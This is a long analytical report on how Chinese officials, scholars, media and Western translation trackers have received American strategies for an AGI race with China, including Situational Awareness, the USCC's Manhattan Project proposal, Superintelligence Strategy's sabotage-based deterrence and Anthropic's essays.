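# How Chinese strategists read Western writings on the AGI race and deterrence

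## The Western texts and three ways Beijing could take them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Since 2024 several American authors, including the head of an AI company, a former chief executive of Google and a commission that reports to Congress, have published strategies for the years when they expect AGI to arrive. China appears in all of these texts, mostly as a rival to stay ahead of and sometimes as a power to deter or bargain with. The authors wrote in English and mainly for Washington. Chinese readers have translated, summarised or cut some of the texts and ignored others, and Chinese officials have publicly answered at least one.

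Some of the texts can achieve their aims without a Chinese reader. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Congress could fund that program whether or not anyone in Beijing had read the report. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). This strategy does depend on Beijing, because a threat deters a government only if that government has heard it, believes it, and thinks it is the target.

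Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the standoff already exists, because any state that fears a rival's AI project has a reason to sabotage it, whether or not that state shares their theory of deterrence. But they also write that keeping the standoff stable could require care, and the measures they list (escalation steps that both sides know, data centres far from cities, some openness about what goes on inside them) depend on both governments working from the same rules.

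Chinese strategists may read the paper without believing it. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, one of its three authors and then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Two months later he co-authored this paper on mutual restraint. A Chinese analyst who knew of both could reasonably wonder which to take seriously.

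### The vocabulary

Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The American texts do not always distinguish it from AGI. According to Lawfare, a national security publication, one of these authors uses "AGI" to mean technology that can do complex knowledge work at or above the human level. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission starts from a similar idea but adds that AGI would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the Commission's plan as a project to build superintelligence.

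In Chinese, superintelligence is 超级智能 and AGI is usually 通用人工智能, which Transformer translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI sounds less dramatic than the English one and suggests a tool with uses in many industries. So although China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions exploring development paths for general AI, that wording alone does not show that Beijing has entered the kind of race the American texts describe.

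A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist the leader militarily. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, illustrates the idea with the Gulf War of 1991 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, the China chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). The coalition's weapons were some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because the machines would do decades of military research in a short time.

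Deterrence means keeping another state from doing something by making it expect to lose more than it gains. Between nuclear powers, it depends on the ability to hit back after a first strike. Strategic stability means that no nuclear power gains by striking first or by racing to be able to. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could end that stability, since better sensors might find every submarine and swarms of tiny drones might disable missiles before launch. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear" dominance, which leaves the other side's nuclear deterrent in place, from a "strategic monopoly", which removes it. Even a Chinese nuclear strategist with no interest in AGI itself would have a professional reason to look at the claim about a strategic monopoly.

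A published strategy could also help two rivals coordinate by creating what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Those answers were best only because each person expected the other to think of them too. A published strategy might create a focal point by naming, for example, a kind of AI project that neither government should start in secret. But that rule would have to stand out to both governments, and each would have to expect the other to see it.

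### Seven texts

The other four texts came later. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario that AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes as outlining a US-China race to superintelligence. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote two of the texts. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) surveys the risks of powerful AI, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for slower progress in what models can do. Between these two essays, Anthropic published *2028* (2026), a policy paper that describes one future in which the United States leads by a wide margin and another in which China has nearly caught up.

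| Text | Date | What the author asks of Washington | What the author writes to or about Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Secure the AI labs against spies, build the computing clusters at home, build AI for defence | Expects an all-out Chinese effort; would offer a deal once the United States is clearly winning |
| Annual report, U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | November 2024 | Fund a race to AGI and give it national priority | Describes a China that wants to displace the United States; the AGI recommendation offers it no terms |
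| *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues | March 2025 | Deter dangerous AI projects, keep chips from rogue actors, make chips at home | Warns that China "would not sit idle" while America sought a monopoly |
| "AI 2027", Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | No direct request; a forecast in story form | Casts China as the other runner in the race |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei | January 2026 | Strict export controls on critical hardware, legal limits on AI surveillance | Ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he worries about |
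| *2028*, Anthropic | May 2026 | Close gaps in the chip controls, stop Chinese labs copying American models, promote American AI abroad | Names a Chinese lead as a grave threat; supports safety talks with Chinese experts |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei | September 2026 | Slow the pace, keep the chip restrictions | Calls a Chinese lead dangerous and China's cooperation necessary |

The offers to China usually come with a condition. Aschenbrenner would promise Beijing non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. He would make this offer only once China's leaders know they have lost. Anthropic expects safety talks to go best while the United States holds a large lead. The last essay in the table has three steps, which Kumari (2026) lists in *AI slow down* as outside evaluators inside the companies,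 coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally global coordination, the first step to include China.

A Chinese reader can therefore find both an invitation to cooperate and a plan for containment in the same document. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that tighter chip controls will undermine the cooperation Anthropic hopes for. He may be wrong about the policy as a whole, and he grants that the controls might be justified anyway, but readers in Beijing can see the same tension.

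### Who "Beijing" is

The Party leadership seldom comments on foreign essays, and its priorities are easier to find in its plans. According to Transformer, AI Plus, the policy of spreading AI through industry, services and government, contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence. Ministries speak more often, within their own areas. The Foreign Ministry answers questions on global governance, the Commerce Ministry rejects American complaints about copied models, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, has compared AI in the *People's Daily* to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

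Military authors write about "intelligentization", the spread of AI through the armed forces. According to Anthropic, strategists in the People's Liberation Army see it as their way to catch up with the American military and then pass it. State think tanks advise the ministries. University scholars have more room to publish, and they also meet foreigners. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, for example, took part in a panel on the existential risk of AI that the US senator Bernie Sanders hosted in April 2026. This report uses "strategists" to mean officials, military authors, state think tanks and scholars of international relations.

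AI companies are another audience. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they are pursuing AGI. Anthropic notes that Chinese company executives complain of a chip shortage while officials and state media call the export controls futile, though Anthropic has an interest in this point because it wants the controls tightened. Tech media, such as the WeChat accounts AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), each with millions of followers, summarise Western texts for people who follow the industry, and users of the question-and-answer site Zhihu then argue about them. Most of the direct evidence of how Chinese readers take these texts comes from these commentators, both journalists and forum users.

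Their reading might reach the strategists, according to AI Frontiers, which examined more than 60 mainland media sources. It cites research by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment on how Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers carry foreign debates into the making of AI regulation. The argument is reasonable for regulation but weaker for the people who plan for war, and a popular summary on WeChat is poor evidence that the reading has reached any of them.

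State newspapers belong to neither group. They are official but written for the public, and *China Daily*, which is in English, is written largely for foreigners. Its editorials are good evidence of what the state wants outsiders to hear, but weaker evidence of what planners tell each other.

### Signal, threat or noise

A text works as a coordination signal when a strategist takes it to point to a shared interest or a possible rule. Evidence of this reading would be a counter-proposal, visible restraint, or use of the text's own terms. Using the terms is not enough by itself, because critics also repeat the terms they attack. A Chinese article that mentions MAIM is evidence of this reading only if its author treats the sabotage problem as one China and the United States share, or suggests a better way to handle it.

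Readers treat a text as a threat when they take it as proof of hostile American intent. They may respond by protesting, guarding data centres and research more closely, or speeding up AI development. Amodei's September essay drew protest. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, asked about the essay, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

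American authors may find such a response unfair, since they think of their proposals as defensive. International relations scholars call this problem the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself look to another like preparation for attack. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* faults Amodei for leaving the idea out. American language can also affect debates within China. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai complained about the opening of the US government's new AI Action Plan, which speaks of a race for "global dominance". The participant said such language made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails.

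Faster development is the weakest of the three signs that Beijing read a text as a threat. China has other reasons to build chips and train models, so a new subsidy is evidence only if someone in China links it to the text. A statement published soon after a text needs the same kind of link. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, a top Chinese security official published an article accusing "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold back others. KPBS takes this to mean the United States but does not connect it to Amodei, and an article of that length was quite possibly finished before his essay came out.

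A text is noise if strategists do not read it, or read it without drawing any strategic conclusion from it. It can be noise even if it gets a million views on WeChat, or appears in a footnote of a think tank report whose argument does not depend on it.

Actual replies do not always fit a single reading. *China Daily* described the September essay, and the support it won from other American AI executives, as a coordinated attempt to blunt China's advance, which is a threat reading. The same article, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, also argued that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and pointed to a planned safety dialogue between them. It rejects Amodei's motives but accepts part of the problem he describes.

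Commentators often produce another mixture, keeping the technical forecast and dropping the strategy. Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial news provider, published a nearly complete translation of *The Adolescence of Technology*, but AI Frontiers found that it left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party. Someone who read only that version would learn that very powerful AI may be near and may be hard to control, but not that the author regards the Chinese government as the chief danger.

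Reading the forecast without the strategy could make people in China more careful. It could also persuade them that AGI is close while leaving out how an American government might respond if they pursued it. Aschenbrenner expects the Party to compete in earnest once it "wakes up to AGI", and such a reading could prompt that.

### When there is no answer

If no Chinese military journal ever mentioned *Superintelligence Strategy*, there could be several reasons. The journals' contributors might not know the paper, might find it irrelevant, perhaps because they think of AI as something like electricity, or might think the subject too risky to discuss. Authors and editors who expect trouble can censor themselves without an order from the state. AI Frontiers leans towards self-censorship as the explanation for the cuts in media coverage, because four of the original texts are freely accessible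 in mainland China and some outlets discuss the rivalry openly. It also suggests that readers of tech news care more about technology than geopolitics, which would also fit the omissions.

The fourth possibility is secrecy. A planner who expected American sabotage of Chinese data centres would have good reason to protect them but very little reason to publish an article about it.

If an institute writes regularly about American chip controls, also a sensitive subject, but never about deterrence by sabotage, lack of interest is a better guess than fear as the reason for its silence. A translation on a large website shows that a text was available, but not that any particular strategist read it. There is no similar check for secrecy. From outside, a government that secretly takes the texts seriously looks the same as one that dismisses them as noise, until a change in its budgets or in where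 it builds data centres reveals the difference. This is a problem for Washington as well as for historians, because if the Chinese government took an American threat seriously and told nobody, American officials would have no way of knowing that the threat had worked.

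## 2018 to 2023: How Chinese writing on AGI came to be tracked in English

American officials who do not read Chinese depend on translators to learn what Chinese authors think about AGI. Between 2018 and 2023, three sources began to supply such translations regularly: Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing. None of them systematically follows how Chinese readers receive Western texts on AGI, so when the American strategies of 2024 and 2025 appeared, no tracker was recording who in China had read them.

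In *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*, Ding (2019) wrote that Chinese outlets were already translating and analysing big Western developments within a day or two. His examples include a report on the malicious use of AI and an op-ed by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. He drew on outlets including AI Era and Synced, which later summarised the American strategies too. Ding wanted to correct the imbalance in translation by putting Chinese writing into English, not to find out what Chinese readers made of the Western work.

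### ChinAI

Ding started the newsletter in 2018 as a graduate student at Oxford, where he was China lead for the Governance of AI Program at the Future of Humanity Institute. About three years later he told McKinsey that each week he usually translated in full an article, white paper or blog post he had really enjoyed reading. Others have also contributed translations.

In some issues Ding instead previews ten recent articles from what he calls his usual sources, and readers vote on which he should translate next, with paying subscribers' votes counting for more. The sources in one such issue of ChinAI, from mid-2026, include the technology sites Huxiu and Leiphone, a software developers' network and a think tank under the industry ministry, but no military journal. The ten articles included one on why customers return companion robots and one by Li Ruixiang, a researcher at Xiamen University,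 who argued that American AI companies had become almost sovereign powers and that China should keep its own firms from going the same way. Ding previewed Li's article in two sentences, and whether he would translate the rest depended on the vote.

Ding has sometimes covered AGI. In 2018 he devoted *ChinAI Newsletter #14* to an essay by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. In the headline, Ding asked whether Zhao was "the Bostrom of China", referring to Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) and headed the institute where Ding worked. Zhao considers superintelligence an existential risk and sets conditions for living with it. Energy would have to be so plentiful that people and machines need not compete for it, and any AI that tried to change its own programming would have to trigger a kind of self-destruction bomb. He also wants a new world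 politics based on his idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven".

Zhao, a scholar at a state think tank, wrote this early Chinese proposal for coordination six years before *Situational Awareness*. His essay does not respond to an American strategy, though, and Concordia AI noted in 2023 that observers did not generally regard the academy as a key actor in Chinese AI policy.

Ding thinks Western observers overrate Chinese AI. In 2019 he pointed to an essay in which Li Guofei, a respected figure among Chinese investors, reported that Tencent's customer data was scattered among rival departments and that few of its engineers worked only on improving algorithms. In his academic work, Ding treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, whose effect on national power depends on how widely it spreads over decades. Someone with these views will tend to prefer articles about bottlenecks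 and slow adoption to speeches about the approach of AGI. He may well be right about the bottlenecks, but a person who read only ChinAI could underestimate how much Chinese authors talk about AGI.

### CSET

CSET, founded in January 2019, mostly translates documents such as government plans and draft standards, along with some speeches and articles. An outside company, Etcetera Language Group, has produced many of the translations, and CSET's Ben Murphy, who spent 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency, manages the work. Each translation names the Chinese author and publisher and links to an archived copy of the original, so readers of Chinese can check the translation.

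Anyone can ask CSET for a translation, but it reserves the right to decline, to put other requests first or to limit who sees the result. The time between publication and translation varies widely. CSET translated one technical standard for generative AI about five weeks after its publication in February 2024, but CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* lists a draft on training data that came out in April 2024 and appeared in English in November 2025.

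CSET also runs Scout, a search tool for Chinese technology news, and publishes a digest of its editors' choices. One issue, *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), covers May 11 to July 21, 2026. Its nearly 30 items deal with chips, company funding, robots, minerals, standards and similar subjects. Anthropic had published *2028* that May, but no item covers how Chinese readers received it or any other Western text on AGI.

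CSET's analysts have looked at AGI more directly. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) described about 30 Chinese organisations working in machine learning, brain-inspired AI or brain-computer interfaces, three fields they thought might lead to general AI. They picked organisations for doing this work, so their survey shows that several routes had support but not what share of Chinese AI research was aimed at AGI.

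Hannas and colleagues also proposed a "watchboard", a monitoring system with a list of warning signs. These included any published statement about an "AI arms race" and talk of a "singleton", Bostrom's word for a single agency controlling the world, which they matched with 霸, the Chinese character for a hegemon. A working system of this kind might have caught a Chinese think tank discussing a decisive strategic advantage, though it was meant to detect Chinese progress. Hannas and colleagues describe a pilot and ask for a team of about eleven.

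The search terms would also have needed work. The list translates "superintelligence" as 超智能, and a search for that exact string would miss the more common 超级智能. It translates "intelligence explosion" as 知识爆炸, which means "knowledge explosion". Hannas and colleagues call the list a first attempt.

Their most useful item for a study of strategists is in an endnote: a 2018 article in *China Military Science* in which two authors from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences called for more research into using AGI, and even more advanced AI, in weapons development.

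The CSET group worries about China getting ahead. In a 2022 paper, it warned that too much caution about general AI could give a rival a lead that may be impossible to close, and said the ability to monitor Chinese technology will decide whether liberal democracy survives. More recently, in response to op-eds by Eric Schmidt and Jack Shanahan, CSET insisted that China had not given up on AGI even as it spread practical AI through its economy. Analysts with these concerns will naturally collect declarations of ambition and may give less attention to Chinese scientists who think AGI is far off or not worth pursuing.

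### Concordia AI

Concordia AI works from inside China. Its first newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1* (2023), announced an issue roughly every two weeks on how China deals with AI risks, especially extreme ones. It also announced a website of translated statements by Chinese experts. That October, the organisation published the first *State of AI Safety in China*, a report of about 160 pages, and it has since published new editions, the latest in July 2026. The reports cover regulation, diplomacy, technical research, company practice, expert views and public opinion, but have no heading for military writing.

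The first newsletter reported on the UN Security Council's first formal meeting about AI, held in July 2023. Zeng Yi, a scientist who advises the Ministry of Science and Technology, told the Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction and that people had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In the same speech he accused a "certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. Concordia read the remarks on human control as a sign that the Chinese government was aware of extreme risks, but said it remained to be seen whether the government was willing to act on them.

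Concordia also helps organise some of the events it reports on. In June 2023 it co-hosted a forum in Beijing where Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao discussed how countries might cooperate before an AGI arms race began. Concordia says it takes no money from any government or political group. Its founder, Brian Tse, told The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that it also takes part in national standards committees, advises government bodies and helps AI companies write safety frameworks. These ties give it access that foreigners lack, but also a reason to avoid writing harshly about the institutions it works with. Tse was previously affiliated with the Oxford group where Ding worked, so two of the three trackers share some intellectual background.

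Concordia came closest to recording how Chinese experts responded to a Western text. According to the executive summary reprinted in *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), several Chinese experts signed the open letters on advanced AI from two American organisations, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. A signature is good evidence that the signer knew the text and accepted it, at least in outline. But these letters were about the dangers of AI itself, so a Chinese scientist could sign either one without taking a position on American strategy towards China.

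China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue but warns that the search for common ground can hide important differences. It argues that the Communist Party's goals for AI limit what scientists and companies can do, and that parts of what the state calls AI safety would be unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Concordia's reports are more likely to understate this problem than to overstate it, because the organisation exists to promote cooperation.

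The effect of these standpoints is clearest where two trackers quote Zeng. Hannas and colleagues cite him as a safety advocate who still backs general AI, because he thinks a narrow system will run into situations it was not built for and some general ability might make it more reliable. A year later Concordia reported his warning about extinction. Zeng may hold both views, and both trackers quote him accurately, but an American who had read only one of them would have the wrong idea of him. The CSET watchboard even lists announcements of AI safety research among its possible signs of progress towards advanced AI, whereas Concordia would report them as encouraging news.

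### General, strong and safe

English readers also depend on how translators render a few terms. In an interview with Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, Hannas and Chang gave a short history of the Chinese term for AGI. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s, and his colleague Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能, literally "general artificial intelligence", for the same idea. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but had kept "AGI" because people might misunderstand "GAI".

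In 2022 Hannas and colleagues had argued that the difference in word order mattered. They wrote that "artificial general intelligence" suggests a copy of human intelligence, while the Chinese term means broadly capable AI that might be weaker than a person, equal to one or stronger. In the interview, Hannas and Chang said that Chinese documents use the two terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese, and that both countries have the same goal. The two positions lead to different translations, but they do not flatly contradict each other, because a Chinese author could write "AGI" in brackets without thinking of a human-like machine.

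CSET's translators have followed the 2022 view. In a note to their translation of Yuan (2025), *Song-Chun Zhu*, they explain that they chose "general purpose AI" because Chinese writers usually do not mean AI that resembles human cognition by the original term. But "AGI" would have suited this article well. It reports an interview with Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist who leads Peking University's AI institute and sits on a national political advisory body. Zhu says general AI must think and hold values as people do, and he based his test for it partly on tests that track infant development.

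Zhu also argued that the contest over general AI is a struggle to control the narrative. In his account, Americans present data, computing power and chips as barriers no other country can cross, which draws capital to the United States and makes researchers and investors elsewhere lose confidence. He wanted China to stop chasing foreign narratives. Zhu treats American talk about AGI as a form of pressure, which is close to reading it as a threat, but he names no American text. The alternative he proposes, AI that learns from small amounts of data, is also the research programme he leads.

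An older term, 强人工智能, means "strong AI". In English the phrase comes from the philosopher John Searle, who used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. Chinese authors may mean this or just a very capable machine. The 2018 article by two military authors uses 强人工智能, which CSET's endnote translates as AGI, so a search of Chinese journals for 通用人工智能 alone will miss it. Ding reported in 2019 that Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University had argued that researchers should stay away from strong AI even if it is possible. If Zhou meant a machine with a mind, his warning need not apply to a colleague who works on general AI. The 2022 CSET paper also mixes the two terms, saying that the Fudan University philosopher Xu Yingjin favors "strong AI" and then quoting him on "general AI".

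安全 (*anquan*) is harder to translate because it means both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety usually concerns accidents and loss of control, while security concerns attackers, leaks or threats to the state. CSET translated the title of SAC/TC260's February 2024 standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), but an issue of ChinAI on later changes to the standard called it a "security" standard. The standard includes a check on the supply chain for a model's hardware and software, which fits "security" better.

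Always translating the Chinese term as "safety" can overstate Beijing's concern about runaway AI, while always using "security" can hide that concern where it exists. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that earlier Chinese policy was mainly about security and sovereign control of AI. It traced the first hint of concern about frontier AI safety to September 2021, when a committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control. The norms were not binding and came from one ministry.

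An official English version does not necessarily settle what a Chinese term means. Concordia AI noted in its review of 2024 that the official English text of a major Party decision that year used "safety" where some earlier documents had used "security". That could reflect a change in policy, or only a change in what the state wanted foreigners to read. Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues (2025), in *China x AI Reference list*, warn that official English versions sometimes differ from the Chinese in important ways, and that machine translation will not show why a Party document chose one word over another. At CSET, much depends on Murphy, whom ETO describes as the "sole creator and final arbiter" of its glossary of Chinese technical terms.

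### Weighing a public statement

Even a correct translation doesn't show whether the speaker meant what they said. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* offers some sensible rules for judging this. Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and a prominent person may sometimes repeat a message because they were told to. But experts have considerable room to say what they think on questions the leadership has not settled.

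AGI seems to be a subject of this kind, since Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* describes official Chinese statements about it as cautious. The official line on rivalry with the United States, by contrast, is clear. Concordia pointed out that Zhang Jun's complaint about technological hegemony is a standard formula, so a scholar who repeats it reveals very little about his own opinion and nothing about whether he has read an American strategy. A scholar who gives a date for AGI, or says that Chinese laboratories neglect its dangers, reveals more.

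A statement's audience also affects its value as evidence of debate inside China. Most of the statements Logogram examined were in Chinese, and experts often made them at events in China that nobody promoted abroad. Logogram therefore finds it unlikely that these statements were a performance for foreigners, as some Westerners suspect of Chinese talk of AI risk. Zeng's speech at the United Nations is weaker evidence than a similar speech in Beijing would be. Zhu's interview falls somewhere in between, since the outlet that published it belongs to a state news agency whose audience includes the Chinese diaspora and foreigners with ties to China.

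Logogram also checks what the experts have done. Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, wrote in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain, and in 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause. He later said that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, but his academy has produced little research on safety. Zhou Bowen came to the subject later, but his words deserve more weight because the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which he directs, does some of the best safety research in China. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University has warned about unreliable AI for years, and he is also chief scientist of a company that sells protection against it.

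Logogram suspects that some experts speak about AI risk partly out of vanity, to join a global class of far-sighted technologists, especially those whose interest is recent and whose remarks are vague.

These tests favour the 2018 military article. It appeared in Chinese, in a professional military journal, well before ChatGPT made the subject popular. But it shows only that two officers or academics wanted more research and that an editor agreed to print their request. Calls for research are also a common way to seek funding, in China as elsewhere.

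## 2024: "Situational Awareness" and the call for an AGI Manhattan Project

When Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* on June 4, 2024, he thought the Chinese government had not yet recognized the importance of AGI. The best Chinese models were about as good as those of second-tier American labs, he wrote, and one had nearly the same architecture as a model Meta had released for anyone to use. But he warned against dismissing China. Google had looked far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and a year and a half later it was a serious competitor.

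Situational Awareness predicts that China will "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". It estimates that Huawei's AI chip of the time cost only two to three times as much as an Nvidia chip for the same performance, which a determined government could afford. Electricity for the largest data centres would be harder to find than chips, but China had added roughly as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total.

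The theft matters more to his argument. He credits better algorithms with at least half of all progress in AI, and thinks the West's lead in them could soon be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. But in *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he complains that the companies protect this lead no better than ordinary business software. A finished model is a large file of numbers called weights, and a spy who copied it would not need to train the model.

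Aschenbrenner rejects the objection that stolen secrets are useless without the practical skill of the engineers who produced them. He argues that Chinese labs already know how to run large training jobs, and that someone could explain the rest in an hour's phone call. The Chinese company DeepSeek's models of early 2025 suggest that he was right about the labs' skill. They also make theft look a little less decisive than he thought, since such skilled engineers can work out many things for themselves.

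### A state project, and an offer to the losers

Aschenbrenner predicts in *The Project*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on government control, that the United States will have some form of state AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the companies would work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He says he is mainly predicting this, not recommending it, but he also writes that an early start would be better than a late one and that the project is the only sane option. A reader in Beijing could understandably take the chapter as a recommendation.

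He calls the hope for a safety treaty with China "fanciful" as long as the race is close. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads and could gain little by cheating, whereas if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a government could win the race by cheating. He would therefore wait until America is clearly winning before making Beijing an offer. The offer would also require other countries to give up their own superintelligence projects in return for a US promise not to use superintelligence to attack them.

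From Beijing's perspective, this offer is hard to trust because Aschenbrenner also expects the winner to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they can be used. Only American goodwill would then hold the United States to its promise. He wants a deal partly to head off last-ditch sabotage, and says in a footnote that states will have a big incentive to disable a rival's computing clusters before that rival's lead becomes permanent. A Chinese planner who believed his forecast would have reason to act early rather than wait for the offer.

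### The commission's recommendation

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a similar idea. The commission only advises Congress, but it is an official body, so a foreign government can't dismiss its reports as the opinions of a 22-year-old former OpenAI employee. Its annual report of November 19, 2024 made 32 recommendations, with AGI at the top, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

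*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommends that Congress establish a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defense would give a "DX rating" to items the project needs, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The recommendation does not mention how to keep the resulting system under control.

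Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, searched the report the same day for supporting evidence. He wrote in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the report's 793 pages mention AGI only a handful of times, always in the recommendations.

The chapter's evidence is about Chinese AI in general. It describes more than $150 billion of state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014, a national network of data centres, and about 50 companies developing models. Much of this evidence also shows that China was behind. American export controls had restricted its supply of advanced chips, and Alibaba's chairman said in April 2024 that Chinese firms were at least two years behind their American peers. This is good evidence that Beijing wants a strong AI industry, but it doesn't show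 that Beijing is trying to build AGI.

Lovely avoids claiming that China isn't racing. His best evidence that it isn't is the State Council's 2017 AI plan. The plan set a goal of world leadership by 2030, but its target for the size of the industry, 1 trillion yuan, was only slightly above what market analysts now expect. To Lovely this looks like ordinary industrial policy, and in 2017 it probably was. But a plan written five years before ChatGPT is weak evidence of what the leadership wanted in late 2024.

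He also found technical mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. Most of these don't affect the argument about China. The definition of AGI is a more serious problem, because it covers both human-level AI and something close to superintelligence. Neither Congress, which would fund the project, nor Chinese analysts would know which of the two the United States was trying to build.

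Lovely compares the claim about China to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. The comparison shows that such alarms can be false, but it doesn't prove that the claim about China is false.

The idea persisted after his criticism. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, published a memo, *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition*, that again proposed "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who founded the think tank, co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy* two months later.

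### What Chinese readers made of it

AI Frontiers found 13 Chinese articles on Aschenbrenner's essay, with a total readership probably in the hundreds of thousands. The commentators that covered it included the finance sites Sina Finance and Xueqiu and the *21st Century Business Herald*. AI Frontiers found no state-owned news outlet or state-backed think tank that discussed the essay, though it found at least one for each of the other three texts it studied. The timing may partly explain this, since AGI was a less prominent subject in China in mid-2024 than after DeepSeek's success.

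AI Frontiers does not report how many of the 13 articles mentioned the rivalry with the United States, but its overall figures imply that about half of the articles on this essay and *Superintelligence Strategy* combined did. In articles on all four texts, such mentions were nearly always brief. The rivalry is easy to cut from *Situational Awareness* because the essay's forecasts about computing power, electricity and the arrival of AGI make sense without the chapter on China. An editor in China who wanted to publish the forecasts also had an obvious reason to drop that chapter, which calls the Chinese Communist Party a regime founded on the worship of a mass murderer.

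A second wave of Chinese articles about the essay came about a year after publication, because an investment fund Aschenbrenner had started based on its thesis reported high returns. Lawfare had noted in 2024 that he was already raising millions of dollars for the fund.

One example of this later reading is a summary on the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher by a user called @giantcutie666, who presents the essay as the place where a young genius "wrote down his investment ideas". The user adds that anyone who understood it the year before must be financially free by now. The post is anonymous and is weak evidence of Chinese opinion in general, but it illustrates how some Chinese readers used an essay that Aschenbrenner wrote to warn Washington about China as a guide to picking stocks.

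The fund's success could still have led a strategist who had ignored a young researcher's essay to reconsider it, because good returns are some evidence that Aschenbrenner was right about the demand for chips and power. No Chinese strategist is known to have made this argument in writing.

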